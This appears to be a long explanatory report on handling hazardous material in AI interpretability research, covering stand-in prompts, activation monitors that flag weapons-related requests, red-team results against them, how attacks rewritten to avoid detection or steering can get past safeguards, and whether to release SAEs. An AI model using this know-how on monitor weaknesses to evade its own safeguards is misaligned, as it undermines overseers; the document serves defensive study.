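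The researchers next trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The material on the first three came from published research, so it contained related knowledge rather than instructions for weapons. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining on 512 passages. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtered models did, whereas retraining mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after ordinary training.

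The realistic data also allowed a test of imperfect labels. When only half of the training text was labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. Filtering did worse because unlabelled virology text goes straight into the main training data. Real collections of text are never perfectly labelled, so this is probably the most useful result of the second stage.

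The researchers also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the subject to keep. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the loss on the forbidden subjects grew with model size. This makes it less likely that the earlier results were a quirk of small models. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once and the 5-billion-parameter model gave an anomalous result for virology. Resistance to retraining also improved with size, but some improvement was to be expected because the attacker got the same 512 passages each time while the original training data kept growing.

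All three stages measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can complete a task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no production model uses GRAM and that possibly none ever will. It also says that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Stories about aliens can't test for that, because they have little to do with stories about deadlines, while virology is closely tied to medicine.

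### Synthetic prompts

Training a classifier takes more examples than specialists can comfortably write, so researchers often have a model write them. Anthropic did this in 2024 for its bioweapons classifiers. That work is still a good record of how synthetic data can mislead, though it is now mainly of historical interest because developers now run activation monitors on live models.

The researchers trained classifiers on raw activations and on SAE features, using synthetic prompts for both. They tested both kinds on other synthetic datasets and on one human-written dataset. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

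SAE features most clearly outperformed raw activations on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64. The features scored 0.96 and put 4% of pairs in the wrong order, while raw activations scored 0.90 and put 10% in the wrong order. But raw activations did slightly better on the human-written prompts.

Two choices also helped on synthetic data but not on the human set, so a team with only synthetic prompts would have adopted both. The first was training the SAE on extra synthetic biology text. The second was using each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt instead of its activity on the last token.

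Part of the trouble was that the classifier learned to treat academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. A feature that responded to requests for such formatting was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers added such formatting to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated almost all of them harmless. Removing the feature and retraining lowered performance on several synthetic sets but made no difference on the human one.

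The SAE helped reveal this flaw. The classifier trained on raw activations had it too, but nobody could have seen it by looking at its weights. A team that prefers raw activations for its final probe could still train a second probe on SAE features to find out what is wrong with its prompts.

The problem extends beyond this dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts rely heavily on instruction structure and certain trigger words. In one case, accuracy fell from 100% to 27.5% after the researchers cleaned the prompts to control for these patterns.

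Synthetic prompts aren't automatically safe, either. A harmful question belongs in the same hazard tier whether a person or a model wrote it, and a model can generate ten thousand of them in an afternoon. The main advantage of synthetic prompts is that researchers can control how they vary, so the disease team can ask for pairs that differ only in intent, with the same length, tone and vocabulary.

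### Redacted text

Redaction keeps a real prompt but removes the dangerous details. It works well for a printed example, as in Morise's steering paper, but it can distort the results of an experiment. If every harmful prompt has a blank and no harmless one does, a probe can score 100% by detecting blanks. Researchers would have to blank out comparable words in the harmless prompts. They should also ask a specialist to try to fill in the gaps, since the rest of a sentence sometimes reveals the missing word.

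Replacing the details with false ones avoids leaving blanks but creates other problems. No published study seems to have compared redacted prompts with the originals, and the nearest evidence comes from training data. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite the WMDP biology papers with incorrect information, producing one version with subtle errors and another full of irrelevant school biology. They added this text to a model's training data, hoping to reduce its knowledge of the real subject further than filtering had, but the model's WMDP scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the text still sounded enough like biology to help the model spot likely answers, which would mean that text stripped of accurate facts can still contain clues that raise test scores.

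Replacing the model is sometimes easier than replacing the prompts. O'Brien and colleagues released versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on data from which they had removed dangerous biology. These models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text. The disease team could use one to test its software for generating and storing answers, with much less risk that an answer will contain anything useful for causing harm. The prompts would still have to leave out technical details, because a filtered model can use information in its prompt.

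### Testing whether a result transfers

A stand-in is useful only if results from it hold for the real material, and a team can test this without much hazardous text:

1. Before the experiment, write down the claim that has to transfer and the result that would count as failure.
2. Match the harmful and harmless examples in length, format and vocabulary. Then see how well a crude rule does, such as counting words or looking for keywords. If it does well, fix the examples.
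3. Train on one stand-in and test on a different one. If the result doesn't survive that, it is unlikely to survive the real material, and the team can stop there.
4. Run the finished method once on a small set of real prompts that nobody used for training or tuning. The people approved to handle the set should report only the scores.

Suppose the disease team wants to train its probe without prompts about disease. It writes questions about growing marrows, some that a gardener might ask and some that a person might ask in order to ruin a neighbour's marrows. The probe classifies 92% of them correctly, compared with 55% for a keyword rule. The team then tests the probe on 100 real public-health questions, half of them with harmful intent and none with technical details, and it classifies 74 correctly.

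Guessing would get half right in both tests, so the fair comparison is between the margins over 50%:

T = (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.92 − 0.5) = 0.57

A little over half of the probe's advantage transferred. The team had decided beforehand that it needed T to be at least 0.8, or about 84% accuracy on the real questions. The probe's accuracy was 74%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 82%, so even the top of the range is below the threshold. The probe has learned something about hostile intent in general, but not enough for the team to rely on the marrow questions as stand-ins.

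A smaller test might have been inconclusive, because with 15 right out of 20, the confidence interval would run from 53% to 89%. The probe could then be barely better than guessing or good enough to pass comfortably. The team should work out how many real prompts it needs before collecting any, because a set that is too small exposes people to hazardous text without showing whether the probe works.

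Claims that one method beats another need a separate test, as the reversal on Anthropic's human-written prompts shows. That test depends on the prompts where the two methods disagree. Suppose a probe on SAE features and a probe on raw activations disagree on 15 prompts, and the SAE probe is right on 9 of them. Two equally good probes would split at least that unevenly about 61% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the SAE probe is better.

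Li and colleagues tested whether results on WMDP's public questions transfer to more sensitive ones. While building the benchmark, they removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy, and few other stand-ins have similar support. However, with only 122 questions, each score on the private set is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The private questions also came out of the same writing process, so their correct answers may tend to be longer than the wrong ones, as in the public set. In that case, some of the agreement would reflect answer length rather than knowledge of biology.

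### What a stand-in can never show

Even a good stand-in can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because the questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, and a model might know some of that without knowing the related material the questions cover. A high score also proves little, because a model can know many separate facts and be unable to combine them into a plan. No stand-in can measure uplift, because uplift depends on the details that the researchers removed.

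Harmless topics also don't trigger the responses that developers train models to give to dangerous subjects. An experiment about marrows can show how a model represents spite towards a neighbour, but not what happens inside the model when it recognises a weapon and declines to help.

The transfer test shows only how the probe handles the kinds of real prompts it includes. The disease team's 100 questions contain no technical details, so even a perfect score on them would not show how the probe handles an expert who writes only technical details and never mentions a motive.

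## Working with hazardous material when stand-ins fail

To test its probe on an expert who writes only technical details, the disease team needs prompts that contain such details. Its review record requires a new review first, so the team goes back to its two outside reviewers and asks for permission to write a limited number of Restricted prompts.

Most studies never need hazardous material. For example, a team comparing two designs of sparse autoencoder can use harmless text. The usual exception is research on detectors meant for real use, which read a model's activations and flag requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

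### How an activation monitor works

A monitor of this kind is a probe that runs while people use the model. It reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. Developers train it on requests labelled harmful or harmless and then choose a threshold. When a request scores above the threshold, software blocks it or passes it to a slower and more accurate classifier.

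The probe gives each token a score, and the monitor must combine those scores into one decision. Averaging them works badly on long requests. Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 in a row score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.88, so a monitor with a threshold of zero lets the request through. If the monitor instead averages each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest average, the score is 5 and it flags the request. However, a long harmless text contains more runs than a short one, so this monitor is more likely to flag it by mistake.

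Developers judge a monitor by the share of harmful requests it flags (its detection rate) and the share of harmless requests it flags (its false-positive rate). The false-positive rate has to be tiny because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the others will raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

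### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's earlier monitors were separate language models that read the text itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company generated their training text from a written list of harmful categories. Adding a list of harmless categories made the monitors significantly better.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that screening every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost. In 2025 they tested cheaper monitors that reuse the main model's activations. They trained these monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 variations on a fixed set of dangerous biology questions and another 2,500 prompts that outside testers had used to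 get harmful answers from a model.

The best linear probes did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. The simplest probe used about 0.1%. A monitor made by retraining a copy of the main model's last layer worked better than the probes. It used roughly 4% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic withheld the model's architecture for commercial reasons.

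Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the monitors only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, since a monitor that needs a higher rate is useless in practice. Their harmless test prompts included many that sound dangerous, so false positives would probably be rarer on ordinary traffic. The more important limitation is that nobody had yet tried to defeat these monitors directly; the outside testers had attacked different models with different defences.

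Outside testers did attack the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built next. Its probe reads activations from every layer and scores the model's answer as well as the request. This creates a labelling problem, because the label covers a whole conversation but the monitor has to decide token by token, and a conversation that ends badly may begin with small talk. The researchers averaged each token's score with the 15 before it, which gives z̄ₜ, and weighted the training error at each position by

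wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

If a conversation had only two positions, scoring 3 and −1, their weights would be 98% and 2%. Training therefore penalises the probe very little for treating the small talk as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations from testers whose work was not in the training data. This is a good precaution, since a probe could otherwise score well by recognising a tester's habits. The probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would mostly affect scientists doing legitimate biology.

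The finished system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and combines the two scores. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, but their own reconstruction of that older design flagged 0.073%, and an intermediate version without probes flagged 0.036%. The probes seem to have cut computation to about an eighth of what the intermediate version used, rather than reducing false alarms.

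Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the two systems were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable about 15% of the time.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Cyber misuse is harder to separate from legitimate work, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on only 3,175 examples. Cybersecurity experts curated the short attack requests and a set of harmless questions that resemble attacks. The ordinary requests included user traffic with personal information removed. The researchers tested the probes on kinds of text that were not in the training data, as the probes would encounter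 in real use.

The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model given the same task.

| Test set | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |

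The probe did about as well here at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of requests where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. On the other attack sets, the probe missed between 2% and 42% of requests and did worst on those that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. The paper gives no reason to think that probes can stop an attacker who keeps adapting.

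These figures also depend on a value judgement. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by treating a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. When they treated it as fifty times as bad, the same type of probe raised false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary coding requests but missed 16.7% of short attacks. Anyone comparing two monitors should check that their developers set the thresholds in a similar way.

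The small training set is encouraging for teams that want to hold little hazardous text. Anthropic's researchers also found that using more than a quarter of their examples did not improve the 2026 probe. But DeLeeuw found that 22 hazardous prompts were too few to train a useful SAE.

Google DeepMind published the probe designs and the error rates for each test set. It withheld the attack prompts it had improved by automated search and the version of Gemini without safety training that it used when judging whether an attack had worked. Its findings have informed monitors that now run on Gemini.

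### Models of proteins and DNA

For models that read biological sequences instead of sentences, the hazardous material is a genetic specification that a laboratory can follow, not just a description of a pathogen. Researchers can't blank out the dangerous part of a sequence and still test whether a model recognises that part. Reviewers also can't judge a sequence by reading it, so they need software that compares it with known ones.

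SAEBER, a 48-hour project from a 2026 hackathon, shows what a small team can do with public data. It trained SAEs and probes on two models, one that designs proteins and one that predicts their shapes, to separate virulent proteins from benign ones. The dataset had 275 proteins, with 55 kept for testing. The best probe scored a ROC AUC of 0.88, but this fell to 0.82 ± 0.10 when related proteins were kept on the same side of the train-test split. Proteins come in families with similar sequences, so a probe can score well by recognising a family it saw in training.

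The best probe used SAE features and scored 0.05 higher than one trained on raw activations from the same layer. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.10, so it isn't evidence that the SAE helps, particularly since raw activations did better at most other layers.

*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) began at the same kind of event but controlled for shortcuts more thoroughly. Its probes used activations from Evo 2, a model of DNA, to detect genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The researchers paired each of 2,229 resistance genes with an ordinary gene from the same genome, nearly always of similar length and chemical composition, and tested the probes on genomes absent from training. A linear probe scored 0.89. A probe that learned which parts of the sequence to weight most scored 0.98,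 although it was also trained on different labels. Bacterial virulence was harder to detect, at 0.83.

These results suggest that such probes could help screen samples from places like the chicken gut, where some of the training genes came from. They don't yet show that the probes would work on real samples, because the test used simulated short fragments. Guntoro and colleagues keep their code and data private and review requests for access, whereas SAEBER shared its activations, SAEs and probes.

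Developers can also reduce the hazard before interpretability research begins. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. NVIDIA, which worked on the model with Arc, describes the excluded material more narrowly, as viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The narrower description fits better with the success of the bacterial virulence probe, because it does not exclude bacteria.

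*The time window before biological AI spreads* notes Evo 2's resulting weakness on human viruses, which affects vaccine researchers as well as attackers. The exclusion also doesn't prove that the model lacks hazardous information, so *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests for it by probing the model's hidden layers as well as examining its outputs.

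Other developers kept such data and defended the decision. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model of viral proteins as low-risk partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That percentage is weak evidence, since a few sequences could account for most of the danger. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* makes the better argument that its models turn sequences into numbers for analysis and aren't designed to write new ones. An interpretability team that can choose should prefer this type of model, for the same reason it should prefer saving activations to generating answers.

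### How many hazardous prompts a test needs

The disease team's reviewers are willing to allow technical details but want to know how many prompts the team needs. The team expects its probe to detect about 95% of them and wants to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points. The usual formula is

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected detection rate, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² = 202.8, so the team needs 203 prompts.

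A smaller set is easier to protect but leaves more doubt. Each row below assumes that the probe detects about 95% of the prompts.

| Hazardous prompts | Detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% |
| 60 | 57 | 86% to 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| 203 | 193 | 91% to 97% |

With 20 prompts, the probe might miss anywhere from one in a hundred hazardous requests to nearly one in four. Even with 203 prompts, the interval extends almost 4 points below the estimate and only about 2 above it. The simple formula assumes these margins are equal, which is inaccurate for rates close to 100%. If the team needs the lower end within 3 points of the estimate, it should plan for about 315 prompts.

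The right number of prompts depends on the decision the test has to support. Detecting 57 out of 60 would be enough if the team would use the probe at any detection rate above 85%. Writing the prompts in batches can therefore avoid unnecessary work and risk. If the probe detected only 40 of the first 60, its true rate would almost certainly be below 80%, and nobody would need to write the other 143. The team should set the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise it may be tempted to stop whenever the results look good.

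The formula also depends on the team's guess at the probe's true rate. If that rate is 85% instead of 95%, 203 prompts give a margin of about 5 points, and a margin of 3 points would take 545 prompts.

Rewording the same few questions is a poor way to reach the target. If a probe misses a question in one wording, it will probably miss it in others. For k wordings of each question, the effective number of prompts is roughly

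n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how similarly the probe treats different wordings. With 20 questions in 10 wordings each and ρ = 0.3, the 200 prompts are worth about 54 independent ones. Large test sets made from a fixed list of questions, such as Anthropic's 4,000 variations, give less certainty than their size suggests.

None of this prevents collecting thousands of harmless prompts. The team will need about 3,000, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

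### A handling procedure

The reviewers approve 203 prompts. Before anyone writes them, the disease team tests its whole system on the questions about marrows. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that software faults could open a way past their classifiers, and a fault in the disease team's system could write prompts to the wrong folder. Testing with the marrow questions gives the team a chance to find such a fault before the system handles hazardous prompts. The team then follows seven steps.

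1. Keep to the approved number. Each new prompt is one more to protect and adds less certainty than the one before it. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many prompts.

2. Save activations for the prompts and don't let the model answer, because an answer can supply details that the prompt lacks. The cost is that the team can't build a monitor that reads whole conversations, which may be harder to defeat. If a study does have to grade answers, its marking scheme needs the same protection as the answers. Anthropic's schemes list the key information in answers from a model without safeguards, so each is in effect a summary of a dangerous answer.

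3. Have specialists write the prompts to a written specification. They can include the detail that the test needs and no more, while a search of the internet or a model could bring in much worse. They should also write harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones, like those in the Gemini study, where false alarms were far more common than on ordinary requests. A second specialist should check the result, since experts can write something more useful to an attacker than they intended.

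4. Keep the prompts on one machine with no connection to the internet, and download the open model to it. A prompt sent to a hosted model may remain in the provider's logs. The closed frontier model has to run on its developer's machines, so the written agreement should set equivalent rules there.

5. Name the few people who may open the file, and log every time that someone does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that vetting may not predict who will later cause harm and can miss visitors, outside collaborators and hackers. Someone therefore has to read the log regularly. It should identify prompts by number so that it doesn't become another copy.

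6. Have a specialist check every figure and text excerpt before anyone else sees it. For an SAE feature related to weapons, the usual list of top-activating passages could be a ranking of the most hazardous text in the data. Teams often ask a hosted model to name features, which would send those passages off the machine. In biology, charts of which parts of a sequence a probe responds to could draw attention to the parts that matter.

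7. Set a deletion date and name the person responsible for it. People lose interest in a file when a project ends, but it stays just as hazardous. The date should allow time for peer review and cover backups and saved activations. The team can keep the numbered scores and a description of each category, which are enough to check its arithmetic although not to repeat the test.

The two companies disagree, for engineering reasons, about whether to save activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk, which makes it faster to try new probe designs, while Anthropic's researchers found it quicker to recompute them each time. The difference probably comes from the number of layers they read. For 203 prompts, recomputing takes little time and leaves fewer files to protect. If the team does store activations, it should put them in the same hazard tier as the prompts, because they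 might reveal something about the text.

### How handling fails

Most failures are likely to come from carelessness rather than theft. A simple precaution is to put a unique, harmless phrase at the top of the prompt file so that software can find copies on other machines. The phrase must stay out of the prompts themselves, or the probe may learn to detect it.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The set grows | The file contains more prompts than the reviewers approved |
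| The model generates answers | Text files appear among the saved activations |
| Copies leave the machine | A search finds the unique phrase in a backup, notebook or email |
| Access widens | The log shows an account that nobody recognises, or nobody has read the log |
| Excerpts enter everyday work | A slide, chart label or error message quotes a prompt |
| The probe detects the wrong thing | It flags many of the specialists' harmless questions, or a keyword search does almost as well |
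| The test is weaker than it looks | Hundreds of prompts come from a handful of questions |
| Deletion doesn't happen | The date passes without a record, or nobody knows who is responsible |

Searching for the phrase won't find every leak, because someone who copies a single prompt into a chat message will leave the phrase behind. The team depends on that person to report the mistake. If the team usually responds to mistakes by blaming someone, people will quietly delete the message and hope that nobody else saved it. The team should agree beforehand that it won't punish anyone who reports a leak promptly, and that work will stop until somebody has traced the copies and told the reviewers.

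## Deciding what to release

The disease team finishes its tests with a folder of prompts, probes, code and results. Other researchers will want much of it to check the paper and build on it. The files differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker, so the team has to decide on each one separately. It also has to check whether a reader could use a released file to rebuild a withheld one.

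### What each artefact gives away

| Artefact | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | A guide to what the SAE found | A quick way to find features worth steering |
| Text excerpts | Evidence that a label is right | Whatever the excerpts contain |
| Probe weights | A ready-made detector | A crude steering direction, and a detector to practise against |
| SAE weights | Thousands or millions of possible detectors | As many possible steering directions |
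| Steering direction | A test of whether a concept affects behaviour | A ready-made way to change behaviour |
| Prompt dataset | A test that works on any model | Technical details, or a list of what worries experts |
| Code | A way to repeat or correct the study | Saved labour |

Steering can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them, so nobody can release a direction that only defenders can use.

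If a team releases an SAE but withholds the feature labels, an attacker can rebuild them with a little time and money. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, along with the weights of the model that wrote them. They report that the descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated measures and cost little to produce. Researchers label SAE features in much the same way.

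Excerpts are harder to rebuild if they come from a private collection of text. Anyone with the SAE can run their own documents through it, but they can't recover passages they never had. Similarly, nobody is likely to reconstruct a sentence of the training prompts from a linear probe, which summarises its whole training set in a few thousand numbers.

An SAE can also work on models other than the one it was trained on. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, reports that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B reconstruct the chat version's activations well. A team should therefore judge the risk of releasing an SAE by the most capable version of the model that people are likely to use it on, including versions that outsiders have retrained.

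### Weapons-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Golden Gate Bridge feature, also describes a feature for the production of biological weapons. The paper gives the feature's label, its number and a few fragments of text that strongly activate it. The fragments discuss such weapons in general terms and contain no method. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet private, so outsiders can't see the model's activations or use the label and number to steer it. The publication gave attackers almost nothing, but it showed other researchers that a production model has a recognisable feature for this subject, which is useful for building a detector.

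Templeton and colleagues' reasons for withholding other excerpts are a poorer guide to what to release. They left examples for features related to hatred and slurs out of the main paper because they were offensive. They also didn't link to the examples for a general harm-related feature, which they describe as "rather unpleasant". Those are sensible courtesies to readers, but they have little to do with hazard, since a dry paragraph from a methods section is more likely to help someone build a weapon than a page of insults is.

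### Goodfire's filtered SAEs

Goodfire trained its SAEs on open models, so an attacker could run everything it released. Before release, it removed features it considered harmful. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that this removed about 30% of the features from the SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one on Llama 3.3 70B.

Both figures include dead features, which never become active in a large sample of text and are removed for reasons unrelated to safety. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead. Dead features could therefore account for nearly all or hardly any of what Goodfire removed, so the figures don't show that the smaller model had more harmful features.

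Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire traces them to the SAEs' training text, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Goodfire's filter, like Anthropic's choice of excerpts, seems to have caught mostly offensive material rather than material that would help someone build a weapon.

Goodfire offered the unfiltered SAEs to safety researchers who asked by email. It argued that SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect biological risk, because the models were not capable enough, and it promised to keep tracking the risk. That judgement was reasonable for Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, but it gets weaker as open models improve. On cyber tasks, open models now trail closed ones by only months.

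As a second safeguard, Goodfire filtered user inputs and model outputs on its hosted service, which it withdrew in February 2026. The weights are still available, and Neuronpedia, a public interpretability website, offers steering with the 70B SAE. Goodfire's input and output filters worked only on its own service, so only the feature filter applies to downloaded copies of that SAE.

### Gemma Scope 2

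In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a far larger collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, with tools for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for every layer, as well as transcoders, which are related networks that imitate what one component of a model computes. To produce the collection, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

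Neither the announcement nor the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), discusses how people might misuse the tools. The paper comes closest in a list of open problems, where it suggests using the SAEs to detect and fix jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and to help find new ones. It proposes this as a way of testing models, but an attacker could also want to find new jailbreaks.

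McDougall and colleagues used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to adapt the SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma 3. Some of the SAEs may therefore contain features like the ones Goodfire removed, and the paper doesn't report any filtering. Google published the weights under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use and adapt them if they give credit.

The release is easy to defend because Gemma 3 is open, its largest version is modest by current standards, and few universities could afford to produce a collection like this. McDougall and colleagues note that steering vectors and probes take fewer resources to make than a full set of SAEs, so an attacker has much less need of the collection. Leaving out any discussion of misuse is harder to defend, since a paragraph giving the reasons for release would have let the next team check whether they still apply to a stronger model.

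### Public search and steering on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia hosts Gemma Scope 2, Goodfire's SAE and dozens of other collections. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions by typing a description or running their own text through a model. They can also steer models, and according to the site's documentation, they need no setup or specialised hardware.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal activity and abuse of other users, but doesn't mention weapons, hazardous searches or harmful uses of steering. Neuronpedia says it is "not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". Users concerned about privacy may log in with a throwaway account. The site saves searches and steering results so that pages load faster, and other users can't browse them. The terms don't mention anyone reviewing the saved searches and results for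 misuse.

These terms are relaxed, but the added risk is probably small because Neuronpedia works with models whose weights are already public. The site would mainly make misuse more convenient. That could matter more as stronger models arrive, and the site already lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is much newer than the Llama models that Goodfire considered too weak to worry about. A sentence about weapons would be easy to add to the terms, but it would stop hardly anyone unless somebody also looked for violations.

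### Does filtering features protect anything?

Filtering deletes entries from the SAE and leaves the model unchanged. The toy SAE in the first section had a dozen directions in a space of only three numbers. If someone deletes one, combinations of the other eleven can almost certainly still produce it. Real SAEs also have many more directions than the activations have numbers. The filter therefore makes the concept harder to find but doesn't remove it from the model.

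An attacker may not need the features that Goodfire filtered out of its SAEs. Neuronpedia lists SAEs that two other groups trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two models Goodfire used. One entry on the site has a machine-written label for language about disallowed or harmful behaviour. Goodfire's training text is also public, so someone with enough computing power could train an unfiltered SAE much like the original.

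Filters that rely on labels also miss relevant features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists features that were strongly active on harmful prompts but whose automatic labels mention music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Either the labels are wrong or the features respond to something incidental in the prompts, but a person reading the labels would have left them all in the release.

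Some evidence suggests that an SAE gives people more than they could easily make themselves. Templeton and colleagues used subtraction to build steering vectors from the same few examples they had used to find certain features. Most of the vectors failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where steering with the feature worked. Filtering features out of an SAE before release would therefore somewhat hinder an attacker who has few examples and no other SAE. But they caution that simpler methods may do better with more examples. *Steering LLMs* (2026), which argues that SAEs can outperform simple steering methods, acknowledges that its method could bring out dangerous capabilities. It calls the added risk insignificant compared with that of ordinary retraining, which seems right for open models.

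Filtering makes more sense on a hosted service where users choose features from a menu and can't supply their own directions. There it can stop casual misuse and spare people unpleasant text. In downloadable weights it does little against a determined attacker, and it removes the features that someone building a detector would most want. A team that is worried about a particular SAE should decide whether to release it, rather than rely on a filter to make it safe.

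### Staged release

In a staged release, a team first releases its work in a form it can withdraw, then moves to more permanent forms if nothing goes wrong. Goodfire did something like this. In September 2024 it opened a preview for Llama 3 8B, described in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In December it launched a hosted service for Llama 3.3 70B and promised to publish the sparse autoencoder weights within weeks.

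The early stages of a staged release are useful only if somebody learns from them. A host can see which concepts people try to steer, but only if it reads the logs. Each stage needs a question to answer, a date, and a result that would stop the next stage. Without these, staging only delays the release, and a company that has announced a date will find it awkward to miss. Other researchers also can't fully check the work until the release is complete.

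The last stage is irreversible. Goodfire could shut down its service in 2026, but it couldn't recall the weights that people had already downloaded.

Delay works best when it gives a defender time to act or when the information goes out of date. If the disease team tells a developer what its monitor misses, the developer can fix the flaw before the paper appears. Delay doesn't make a file of technical prompts safer to release, because the prompts will also work on future, more capable models.

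### Controlled access

Under controlled access, people have to show who they are and why they want a file. The checks vary a lot. Google's *Gemma Model Card* says that visitors must accept a licence before downloading Gemma 2B and that requests are "processed immediately", so nobody assesses the person. DeLeeuw required a signed attestation for the hazard-adjacent prompts in BioRefusalAudit but published SAEs trained partly on hazard-related text. Goodfire says it carefully evaluates requests for its filtered features but doesn't say what it looks for.

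Even a careful check on who gets access to a dataset will make mistakes. Suppose 500 people request the dataset and one of them plans to misuse it. A check that catches 80% of people who plan misuse and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else will turn away about 25 honest researchers and still have a 20% chance of approving the attacker.

The honest recipients are also a risk, because each of them holds a copy. If each of 475 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

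1 − 0.999⁴⁷⁵ ≈ 38%

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a file, the chance that it leaks is about 1% with ten recipients. The 0.1% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but the risk clearly grows with the number of recipients. A file that hundreds of people hold isn't well controlled, even if the application form is strict.

It is safer to keep the file in one place. Someone who wants to test a new probe on the disease team's prompts could send in the code, and the team would run it and return only the scores. Somebody has to read the code first, in case it copies the prompts into its output. This takes staff time, which is scarce once a project's funding ends. Access by request has a similar problem, because it lasts only as long as someone answers the requests.

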